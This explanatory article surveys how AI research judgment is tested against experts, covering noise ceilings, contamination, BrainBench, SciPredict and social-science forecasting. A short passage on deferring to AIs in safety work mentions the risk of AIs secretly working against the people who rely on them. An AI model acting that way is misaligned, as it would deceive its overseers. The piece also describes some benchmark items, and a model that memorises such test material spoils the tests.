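# Measuring AI research judgment against expert judgment in science and alignment

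## What is compared when an AI's research judgment is tested against experts'

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell, before doing the work, which questions, methods and experiments are worth pursuing and what they will show. In recent years, several groups have tested whether language models have this ability. They usually give a model and a group of human specialists the same task, such as predicting an experiment's result, ranking research proposals or reviewing a paper. They then compare the model's score with the specialists' score, which is called the expert baseline.

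Definitions of research taste vary. The AI researcher Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), described it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from their results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes choosing what to read, while *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) covers only judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known. Drawing conclusions from results is part of research judgment because researchers use their reading of one experiment to choose the next. A model could be good at designing experiments but poor at choosing problems, so a score reflects only the part of research judgment that was tested.

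The rest of research is execution, which Jaffe and Sherburn call implementation and which includes writing and debugging code and running experiments. Tests that score only the end product measure judgment and execution together. An AI agent that codes fast can try forty mediocre ideas and keep the best one, while an agent with an excellent idea may score nothing because of a bug. Test designers therefore remove execution from the model's task. Some show the model finished proposals and ask which is better. Others let it describe experiments, which a separate program then codes and runs.

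Suppose a hospital laboratory has money for one project. Project A would test whether a cheap blood marker reveals an infection some hours earlier than the current test does. Project B would try to find out why the current test misses some patients altogether. Collecting and analysing samples is execution, and the laboratory could do it flawlessly and still have funded the wrong project. Someone asks a language model and five specialists which project to fund. To say who judged better, we need something to compare their answers with.

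### Three yardsticks

One possibility is to compare the AI's judgment with what happened when somebody did the work. But if the laboratory in the example funds A, nobody learns what B would have shown. A tester can pay for both projects, which is expensive, or collect pairs of projects that people have already carried out. The question usually has to be narrower too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) describe two research ideas and ask which works better on a given set of benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring them. Such predictions would be useful because many promising ideas fail when carried out, and a laboratory that could predict the failures would run the better ideas first.

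Unlike the other measures, outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion, so a model that sees something every specialist misses gets a higher score. But an outcome settles only the question that the experiment tested. The blood marker may work even though hardly any hospital needs it. A good idea can also fail because of bad luck or poor execution. Even a careful repetition of the same experiment may give a somewhat different number, so Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran some of their experiments several times to estimate the error that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true average result.

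For many questions, the outcome is unavailable or would take too much money or time to obtain. A hard-to-verify task is one on which no experiment, proof or metric can easily settle who is right. AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, has many such tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give the example of work that depends on forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. They argue that on the hardest of these tasks, testers have to treat human judgment as the truth. Testers then measure the model against expert preferences. Several specialists compare project A with project B, and the model is right if it picks the one they picked.

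Testing a model's research judgment against experts' can show whether the model's opinion could replace a colleague's, which is useful because researchers spend a lot of time asking colleagues for opinions. The test cannot establish whether the experts are correct, and it scores the model as wrong whenever it disagrees with them, even when the model has noticed something they overlooked.

A third kind of test uses how the field later received the work, measured by whether a conference accepted the paper, how often others cited it, or whether other groups took up the direction. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. Zhong and colleagues compare the proposals that models write from the literature of one period with the papers that human researchers published in the next. These records are plentiful and easy to collect,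 and they reflect the decisions of many people who had their own time at stake. They also reflect fashion, the fame of the authors and the size of the field, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed proxy. Reception also gives little evidence about directions that nobody pursued. Zhong and colleagues point out that a proposal that resembles no later paper may still be a good direction that the community has not yet reached, so they also had experts review the proposals.

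### What goes into a score

Most of these tests consist of choices between two options. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these choices that a judge gets right, and guessing gives 50%. The expert baseline for the same choices depends on whether the testers use an average specialist, the best of several specialists or a panel that votes. A model can beat the average specialist and still lose to the panel.

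Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches its success rate. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Two models with the same accuracy can differ a lot in calibration. If the hospital laboratory knows that the model is nearly always right when it reports 95% confidence, it can follow the model in those cases and call a meeting about the rest.

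Contamination means that a model's training data revealed a test's answers, directly or indirectly. For example, a model trained on data from as late as 2026 may "predict" that a method from 2024 succeeded because hundreds of later papers use it. The risk is greatest in retrospective tests, which are about finished work, and smaller in prospective tests, which are given before anyone knows the outcome. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, warns against building new tests from old exam questions. To guard against contamination, test designers use unpublished projects, keep the tasks secret, or check whether models trained before the answers appeared do worse than models trained afterwards.

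Elicitation is the prompting, tools, reasoning time or fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) that testers use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look worse than it is, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, unless contamination explains the high score. Tests can also understate experts' ability, for example by giving them only ten minutes per proposal and no access to the literature.

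Inter-rater agreement is how often two people give the same answer when they judge the same items independently. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) define kappa as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two answers are equally common, 68% agreement gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. To measure agreement with a test's own labels, testers need a held-out rater, a person whose judgments they did not use to make the labels.

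### The noise ceiling

If experts disagree with each other, some of their labels must be wrong, so a judge who was always right would still lose points when scored against those labels. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a judge could reach, and one can estimate it from inter-rater agreement alone.

Suppose that in every pair one option really is better, that each rater picks it with probability p, and that the raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right, which happens with probability p × p, or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). With only two options, two wrong raters have necessarily chosen the same one. So

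agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) treats the same model from the side of disagreement: two raters differ exactly when one of them errs and the other does not, which here has probability 2p(1 − p). Solving for p, and assuming that raters do better than chance, gives

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

If two raters agree on 68% of comparisons, and each independently picks the better of two options with the same probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68. This gives p = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A perfect judge would score only 80% against one rater's labels, because it matches a label only when the rater is right.

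Another expert of the same skill scores 68% on this test, and the ceiling is 80%. People often mistake the first figure for the ceiling. Richie and colleagues collected many claims that a model cannot agree with raters more than raters agree with each other, and showed with simulations that it can. Errors in the labels also shrink the measured differences in accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time matches the labels in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, so a ten-point lead over the experts in real accuracy appears as a six-point lead.

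Testers can raise the ceiling by using more raters. The majority of three independent raters, each right 80% of the time, is right about 90% of the time. Testers can also keep only the pairs on which two such raters agree, which makes about 94% of the remaining labels correct (0.64 out of 0.68). But this changes the test, because the remaining pairs are the ones experts find clearer. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent ceiling is a correlation. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the automatic grading of spoken language, sets this ceiling at the square root of the ratings' reliability.

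The 80% figure depends on the assumptions behind the derivation, including that a right answer exists. If one specialist prefers project A because it is likely to succeed and another prefers B because it matters more, neither has made an error, and p has no meaning. In that case, a model that matches one specialist's choice has predicted that specialist's priorities.

It also treats every pair as equally hard. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) instead assumes that raters always agree on easy items and label hard ones at random. Agreement of 68% then means that 36% of the pairs are easy and 64% are hard, since raters agree by chance on half of the hard ones. A perfect judge matches the labels on all the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, or 68% overall. The ceiling is therefore 68% under this model, compared with 80% if every pair is equally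 hard, and it lies somewhere between the two if difficulty varies less sharply.

The most important assumption is independence. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) weaken it in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, requiring only that a rater is at least as likely as usual to be right on the items that another rater gets right. The average rater's accuracy is then at most the square root of the agreement, apart from a small correction for the number of raters. For 68% agreement, the limit is about 82%. This is looser than 80% because it holds for any number of options and ignores agreement between two wrong raters. It is only an upper bound, so raters who share a bias may be much less accurate than their agreement suggests.

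Suppose raters are asked to pick the better project in each of 100 pairs. In 20 pairs, the worse project uses a fashionable technique, and every rater picks it for that reason. On the other 80, each rater is independently right 90% of the time. Two raters will agree on about 86 of the 100 pairs, which the formula above converts to an accuracy of 92%, but each rater is actually right on about 72. A perfect judge would also match the labels on about 72 pairs, while a model with the raters' bias and skill would match them on about 86, and so would score higher than the perfect judge. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, citing earlier work by Reidsma and Carletta, describe a general pattern in which random errors in the labels tend to make a classifier look worse than it is, while a bias it shares with the raters can make it look better.

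Adding raters from the same community does not correct a bias they share, and neither does adding a held-out rater who has the same bias. Shared bias also limits a method that Xu and colleagues propose for showing, without access to the truth, that a model surpasses the average rater. The method requires the model's rate of agreement with the raters' combined labels to exceed the square-root upper bound on the average rater's accuracy. The comparison is valid only if the model is also right on more than half of the two-way choices that the combined labels get wrong. A model that has learned the raters' bias will fail that condition, and the failure can't be detected from the labels.

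### Why people want the comparison before they defer

Deference is acting on an AI's judgment without being able to check it independently. The hospital's specialists take advice if they fund project B after checking the model's reasons against what they know and finding them good, but they defer if they fund it without being able to assess those reasons. Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to defer to an AI that is more accurate than human experts, and warns that blind deference can mean relying on a system with hidden errors or biases.

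The question is especially urgent in AI safety because some researchers expect to hand over much of their own work to AIs. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses how a developer could justify the claim that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of its four kinds of argument, meant for much more powerful systems, is deference to credible AI advisors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a far-reaching version in which AIs do nearly all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. People can also defer task by task, relying on AIs for some kinds of work and doing the rest themselves.

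Redwood Research argues that relying on AIs will go well only if the AIs are not secretly working against the people who rely on them and are competent at messy, conceptually confusing work where feedback is poor or absent. Comparing AIs with experts helps assess their competence. People who cannot check an AI's answer to a question can look at how it did on similar questions where some yardstick was available, and whether it did better or worse than the specialists they would otherwise have asked. How far that record carries over to questions nobody can check needs a separate argument.

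## Predicting laboratory results: BrainBench and SciPredict

Two benchmarks test how well language models and experts predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Both score predictions against the actual outcomes. On BrainBench, a 2024 neuroscience test, the models beat the experts by 18 percentage points. But on SciPredict, a 2026 test covering physics, biology and chemistry, both the models and the experts got roughly four questions in five wrong.

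### How BrainBench works

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a benchmark built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Each abstract is paired with an altered version that keeps the background and methods but changes the main finding, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". The altered version had to be factually wrong but coherent, so one change often required others. If an abstract reports that one region increases activity in another and later mentions "this increase", both words have to change, or a reader who knows nothing about the brain could spot the contradiction. Neuroscientists on the team created 200 pairs, and GPT-4 created another 100 under their supervision. The scores below are for the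 200 human-written pairs unless stated otherwise.

The test-taker sees both versions and picks the original. The neuroscientists clicked on the version they believed. The models did not answer in words. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in light of the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole passage. For a passage of t tokens,

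perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

A passage has low perplexity if the model gives its tokens high probabilities. Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version separately and took the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. If the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, the model is right. They used the size of the gap as a measure of the model's confidence.

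Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They excluded those who failed two control questions, never moved the rating sliders or admitted to cheating, which left 171. These participants had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 faculty or academic staff and 18 predoctoral students. Each judged nine pairs, six of them written by people, and rated their confidence and expertise on each pair. The team discarded any answer for which the participant recognised the study or took less than five seconds, leaving 1,011 answers to the 200 pairs, or about five per pair.

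### The scores, and whether the models had seen the answers

The models averaged 81.4% and the neuroscientists 63.4%. All 15 models beat the neuroscientists' average, and the models' average was higher in each of the five branches of neuroscience that the journal covers. The models were versions of Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, first released between November 2022 and September 2023. They are very early models by the standards of December 2026, and some were small even when they came out. Models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did about as well as much larger ones. Versions tuned for conversation did slightly worse than the untuned versions.

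The neuroscientists' average includes people judging work far from their own field. When Luo and colleagues counted only the answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the pair being judged, accuracy rose to 66.2%. But the cutoff for that top fifth was only around 50 on a scale from 1 to 100. Neuroscience is a broad field, and few participants are likely to have seen an abstract from their own narrow speciality. The result shows that the models beat neuroscientists in general, but not how they would compare with the handful of people who work on a given question.

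The models might also have seen the original abstracts in training. For all of them except Mistral's, whose cut-off date is unknown, the training data ended in 2022, before the abstracts appeared. It could still have contained preprints, the drafts that researchers post online before publication. Luo and colleagues made several checks for this:

- They compared each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that compresses badly but has low perplexity is probably one that the model memorised. The Gettysburg Address, which is likely to occur many times in training data, showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. This check is weak, because scientific papers that really were in the training data mostly didn't show the pattern either. It would probably miss an abstract that a model had seen once.
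- They looked at publication dates. An abstract from January 2023 is more likely than one from October to have had a preprint in the training data, but the models found the early abstracts no easier.
- They trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test items. The largest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, scored 72%.

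The last check is the most convincing because that model beat the experts even though it could not have seen the answers. Contamination may still have raised the other models' scores, but the models' lead over the experts does not depend on it.

Luo and colleagues used the size of the perplexity gap as a measure of each model's confidence. They sorted each model's answers by gap, divided them into 20 equal groups and found that accuracy rose with the gap for every model. The neuroscientists' accuracy also rose with their confidence ratings. This relationship does not make the models calibrated, because a perplexity gap is not a probability. A user can compare gaps to judge which of two predictions is more likely to be right, but not how likely either is to be right.

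### Is BrainBench too easy?

Wen and colleagues, whose own test is to pick which of two AI research ideas works better, object that telling a real abstract from an altered one is easy, since a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. They are right about the score. Luo and colleagues raised Mistral 7B's score by three points by fine-tuning it on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Phi-3, a Microsoft model about half that size, scored 82.5% without such training.

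The task was not easy for the neuroscientists, but the small models' scores suggest that a model can do well on BrainBench without much ability to reason about experiments. Luo, Sun and Love (2024) took this further in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, using the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on the same neuroscience papers, and it scored 63.5%, compared with the neuroscientists' 63.4%. Another, trained from scratch on those papers alone, did worse at first but reached 63% after they replaced its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with one that keeps more neuroscience terms in one piece. A model this small can do little except learn which words tend to follow which in the literature.

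This has at least two possible explanations. Luo, Sun and Love suggest that many discoveries in neuroscience may largely repeat noisy patterns already present in decades of papers. If so, a program that has learned those patterns really can predict results. Alternatively, the altered abstracts may contain clues that have little to do with the brain, such as a slightly unnatural phrase.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues tested the second explanation by giving the models only the sentences that contained the changed result. Scores dropped a lot. If odd wording in those sentences had given the answer away, the models should have done nearly as well without the rest of the abstract. Scores also fell when the team mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience, so the models were using the background and methods of each particular study.

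That answers the simplest version of the objection, but not a harder one. Researchers write an abstract after they know the result, and they choose the background that leads up to it. An abstract about a brain region that turned out to suppress fear will probably open with earlier findings that make this result seem natural. Test-takers see that framing, which a scientist still deciding whether to run the experiment wouldn't have. The neuroscientists saw the same framing, so the comparison with the models is fair. But BrainBench may partly measure skill at picking up cues in a text about how it will end, which language models have been trained to do.

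### Adding a person to a team of models

Models and neuroscientists tended to fail on different pairs. Luo and colleagues ranked the pairs by difficulty for each model and for the neuroscientists. The rankings correlated at 0.75 on average between two models, but at only 0.15 between a model and the neuroscientists. Some of that difference is probably noise, since the neuroscientists' ranking is based on about five answers per pair. If the rest is real, a person could correct some of a model's mistakes even though the model is better overall.

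In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 100 pairs that GPT-4 wrote, using three conversational versions of Llama 2 and 503 answers from the 171 neuroscientists. Each answer counted in proportion to the team member's confidence in it, and a logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) learned how much weight to give each member. Adding a neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and used only the choices, adding a neuroscientist no longer reliably helped. So the neuroscientists were useful mainly because they were more confident on the pairs they got right.

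Yáñez and colleagues did not use the best available models in this experiment. They chose these models, and the GPT-4 pairs, because the gap between models and people was smaller with them. They note that a model that was never wrong would not need human teammates, so the benefit of combining people and models may shrink as models improve.

### SciPredict: answering without seeing the result

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) usually requires the model to produce the prediction itself. The project came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and took 7,380 hours of expert work. Its 405 questions cover experiments in papers that appeared after March 31, 2025. Half of the questions are from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. Specialists described each experiment's set-up and measurements and wrote a question about its outcome.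 Reviewers removed questions whose set-up gave the answer away.

The questions have three formats. About 40% are multiple choice, with three or four options. One of these describes puzzles and shared food given to two species of capuchin monkey, and asks which species will be more tolerant of company and better at solving the puzzles. Another 28% require a number within a set range. One asks how far a light modulator's output drifts in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels is correct. For the remaining 32%, the test-taker writes a free answer, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro grades it against a list of criteria. A question about dopamine and fear in mice has seven criteria. The published totals add up only if a free answer must meet every criterion to count as right.

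Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models and a separate group of experts, first with only the set-up and the question, then with background knowledge that specialists had collected, mostly from earlier papers. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of those tested. The scores by format are from the test without background knowledge.

| | All questions | All, with background | Multiple choice | Number | Free answer |
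|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 33.5 | 14.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 28.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Experts | 20.2 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 8.9 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7 | 15.8 | 21.8 | 8.6 | 10.9 |

The other models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of Qwen 3, and DeepSeek v3. Without background, all 15 scored between about 14% and 26%. With 405 questions, chance alone could move the experts' 20% by about four points either way. GPT-5.2 and the experts are therefore effectively level, and Gemini 3 Pro is slightly ahead.

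The experts scored 26.5% on the four-option multiple-choice questions, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing. The questions were hard by design, since reviewers made sure each wrong option followed from a reasonable but mistaken assumption.

Background knowledge helped every model, by about three points on average and by almost six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave the experts three more correct answers out of 405. Most models benefited even from facts they already knew, since they did worse when Sehwag and colleagues removed the background facts that the model could state when asked. But when models had to write their own background before answering, they usually scored lower than with no background at all. The models seem to have had much of the relevant knowledge but been unable to tell which parts mattered for the experiment.

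### How good were SciPredict's experts?

Sehwag and colleagues write that they matched each question to people who actively research that area, and about three quarters of the experts had doctorates. But the matching looks looser in their list of who covered what. The fields of the people who answered particle physics questions include zoology, and those for polymer chemistry include digital technologies in education. The list doesn't show how many questions each person answered, so the mismatches may be few. The group was also small. The published percentages for degrees and fields all fit a group of 39 people, including seven physicists, who would have had to cover everything from lasers to nuclear physics. Each question got only one expert answer, so we can't tell how often a second expert would have agreed.

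The experts did worst in chemistry, where they got 9% right, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. Gemini 3 Pro got 26% in chemistry, which accounts for nearly all of its overall lead over the experts. In biology and physics together, it was about one percentage point ahead. Chemists whose expertise better matched the questions might have eliminated the lead.

Web search was off for all the models, because they could otherwise have found the papers and copied the results. This also stopped them from reading older work, which any scientist planning an experiment would do. At least one expert seems to have done so. In an example answer printed by Sehwag and colleagues, the expert predicts a measurement from a particle collider and cites specific figures in earlier papers by number. The prediction, 0.4, was at the upper end of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. If other experts also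 looked things up, the test understates what models could do under the same conditions.

### Knowing when a result is predictable

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and the models to rate how feasible each prediction was, from 1 (impossible without running the experiment) to 5 (very feasible), to test whether the ratings matched accuracy. They report that the experts' accuracy rose with the rating, from about 5% to about 80%, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% at every rating. The table shows the results without background knowledge for the experts and two of the models, with the number of questions in brackets.

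| Feasibility rating | Experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% (65) | almost none | almost none |
| 2 | 6% (135) | 28% (9) | 9% (64) |
| 3 | 12% (49) | none | 16% (31) |
| 4 | 27% (107) | 18% (136) | 23% (301) |
| 5 | 76% (49) | 16% (258) | 34% (9) |

The experts got 37 of the 49 questions in their top group right, and 39 once they had the background knowledge. They got about one in eight of the other 356 right. A laboratory that trusted only the predictions in the top group could have skipped 49 experiments and been wrong about the results of 12, which might be worthwhile if the experiments were expensive.

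Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the failure that Sehwag and colleagues describe. It gave the highest rating to well over half of the questions and was right on 16% of those. GPT-5.2 fits the description less well, because its accuracy rose with each step up in its rating. But it rated three quarters of the questions 4, so its ratings were little help in deciding which predictions to trust.

The experts' advantage also depends on which rating is used. Sehwag and colleagues separately asked the experts and models how confident they were in each answer. The experts were right 12% of the time at their lowest confidence and only 30% at their highest, so they were badly overconfident by this measure. GPT-5.2, the model that best sorted its right answers from its wrong ones, did this about as well as the experts when judged on confidence. It was right on 8% of the questions where its confidence was 2 out of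 5 and on 24% where it was 4, compared with 12.5% and 29% for the experts.

The large gap between the experts' confidence and feasibility ratings is hard to explain, since someone who thinks a result is easy to predict would normally be confident in their prediction. Timing may have contributed. The experts rated feasibility once per question, and in the printed example that rating comes after both of the expert's answers, when the expert had read the background knowledge and had more time to think. An expert who had found an earlier measurement of the same quantity would also have had a good reason to call the question feasible.

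Even so, the feasibility ratings contain information about the questions, because the models also did better on those that experts had rated as more feasible. Experts could therefore sort the questions by feasibility and leave the predictions to a model, but the ratings would first have to hold up in a test with more than one expert per question.

The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. Sehwag and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.46) between scores on SciPredict and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Models have improved enormously on that exam since then and would probably do better on SciPredict too, but the correlation is too weak to estimate how much better. Rerunning the same 405 questions would not reliably measure the improvement, because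 the training data of a 2026 model may include the papers and the published answers.

### Why the two tests disagree

BrainBench always shows the true result as one of two options, so a test-taker who knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2 on average. The neuroscientists' score of 63.4% corresponds to knowing 27% of the answers, which is not far from the 20% that SciPredict's experts got right. The models' 81.4% corresponds to knowing 63%, so guessing explains much less of the difference between model scores on the two benchmarks. Models from 2022 and 2023 did far better on BrainBench than models from 2025 did on SciPredict.

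Some of the remaining difference comes from having to produce an answer. Sehwag and colleagues rewrote their multiple-choice questions as free-answer questions about the same experiments, and scores fell for nearly every family of models. Without the options, a model has to come up with the result itself, as a scientist planning an experiment does, rather than pick the option that best fits the set-up.

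Even with the options in view, Gemini 3 Pro got only 36% of SciPredict's multiple-choice questions right, well below the high scores on BrainBench. These questions require much finer detail than whether an effect goes up or down. One is about how fast hydrogen peroxide breaks down with three copper catalysts at two temperatures. The correct option includes the detail that, at the lower temperature, the reaction with one of the catalysts is at first slower than with no catalyst. Someone who understands the chemistry well could easily miss that. SciPredict's set-ups also come from specialists who were trying not to reveal the outcome, whereas BrainBench uses the authors' own summaries.

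The two studies may disagree about confidence because they measured it differently. BrainBench took the models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the text, while SciPredict asked them to state a number from 1 to 5. Luo and colleagues argue that asking a model in words can give less reliable judgments than reading its probabilities. Sehwag and colleagues used stated ratings partly because the developers of commercial models often don't give users access to the probabilities. The probabilities of SciPredict's models might therefore have indicated which predictions were sound, even though the stated ratings did not. One could check this by giving SciPredict's multiple-choice questions to an open model, whose probabilities anyone can read, and comparing those probabilities with the model's stated ratings on the same answers.

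## Predicting the results of social science experiments

BrainBench and SciPredict mark each prediction as right or wrong. Most social science experiments produce a number, such as how far a message shifts people's support for a policy. A forecaster can correctly predict which message works best but misjudge how well each one works. GPT-4 ranked effects about as well as groups of human forecasters did, but it exaggerated their size. Newer models forecast sizes better, though none of the later studies described below had specialists answer the same questions.

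### Simulating the participants

The best-known test is by Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer, who released it in 2024 as *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in the published version. The experimenters had preregistered their studies, committing to a written plan before collecting data, which left less room to report only favorable results.

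In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different conditions. One group might read an argument for a policy while another reads nothing, and then everyone answers the same question. The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants. They described a person to the model, gave it the text that one group had seen, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this with many different people in each condition and calculated the effect from the simulated answers in the same way as with real data.

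In the 2024 version, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't have got its score by remembering the results. It may have learned a lot from earlier studies of similar questions, as any expert has.

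### Ranking effects and estimating their size

Suppose a health department tests three reminder letters, which raise flu vaccination by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points. A model predicts increases of 3, 6 and 12 points. The correlation between the predictions and the results is 1, because each prediction is three times the actual effect. But the model's average squared error is 28, compared with 7 for predicting that no letter has any effect.

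The department could safely use this model to choose a letter, but not to decide whether the letter's effect justifies the cost of mailing it. Anyone who used the model's estimates to plan the next trial would also recruit too few people. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a threefold overestimate leads to a trial with a ninth of the people it needs.

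Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, measured how much this affected accuracy in the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting zero every time. When Shao and colleagues multiplied each prediction by a constant estimated from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%. The two reductions imply a constant of about one half. The exaggeration is easy to correct if results from similar experiments are available to estimate the constant.

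Small effects can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Researchers sometimes validate a simulation by checking that its effect is within a set margin of the human one. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and 0.2 is by convention a small effect), GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. An equally noisy simulation that ignored the treatment would pass on about 61, because so many of the real effects are close to zero. Better evidence for GPT-4 is that it passed on 16 comparisons where a prediction of zero failed, while a simulation that ignored the treatment would do so on fewer than two.

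### Lay people, experts and students

On the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's predictions. In the 2024 version, these people were lay Americans. Lay people are a stronger comparison here than they would be in chemistry, because they belong to the population under study and can ask themselves how they would react.

The comparison with experts comes from a second archive of 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. A megastudy tests how many different interventions affect the same outcome, for example twenty text messages that all encourage people to exercise. Some are field experiments, which record what people do and not just what they say in a survey. GPT-4's correlations were lower here than on the 70 survey experiments, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Megastudies are probably harder to predict because their interventions share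 the same aim and often differ only slightly in how well they work.

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 researchers predicted the results of one experiment about anger at work. The experiment's 7,665 participants, from 23 countries, watched, heard or read about a man or a woman who responded to an incident with or without anger. They then rated this person on six characteristics, such as competence, warmth and being out of control. The models and researchers predicted how much anger changed each rating, separately for male and female targets and for male and female raters, which makes 24 effects. The experiment ran in 2021 and was still unpublished when the models made their forecasts.

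Lippert and colleagues also tested 223 people from a university subject pool, mostly students, in two groups. The table shows the students' forecasts before they had any help.

| Forecasters | Median correlation of one forecaster or run | Correlation of the average forecast | Squared error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 (50 runs) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
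| GPT-3.5 (43 runs) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Students, first group | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Students, second group | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

A single run of GPT-4 typically ranked the effects better than a single researcher did. Averaging predictions helped the researchers more than it helped GPT-4, and as a group they did as well as the model. GPT-4 is therefore a good substitute for one colleague's opinion, but it had no advantage over a survey of a hundred researchers.

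The students' results show that a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. As groups, the students ranked the effects about as well as the researchers did, but their squared error was at least six times as large. It was even larger than GPT-3.5's, though GPT-3.5's ranking was close to random.

The 24 effects also contain less information than 24 independent effects would. Gender mattered little, so most of the variation is between the six characteristics. A forecaster who ignored gender and knew roughly how anger changes each of the six ratings would have done well. With so few distinct effects, a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4 and the researchers is not evidence that either predicts better. Lippert and colleagues also knew the results when they wrote the prompt, though they committed to a single version to guard against steering the model.

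In a second stage, the first group of students could revise their forecasts using a GPT-4 chatbot, and the second group could use web searches. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web searches. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, and the difference between the two improvements was not. The researchers did not have access to the chatbot, so it is unclear whether it would have helped experts.

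### Newer models and results they could not have seen

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the most recent test. It used 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026, nearly all of them on randomised trials. Each model read the researchers' registered plan and forecast the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants or having access to the web. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its training data ended, and removed papers whose findings had appeared earlier, for instance in a talk or a press report.

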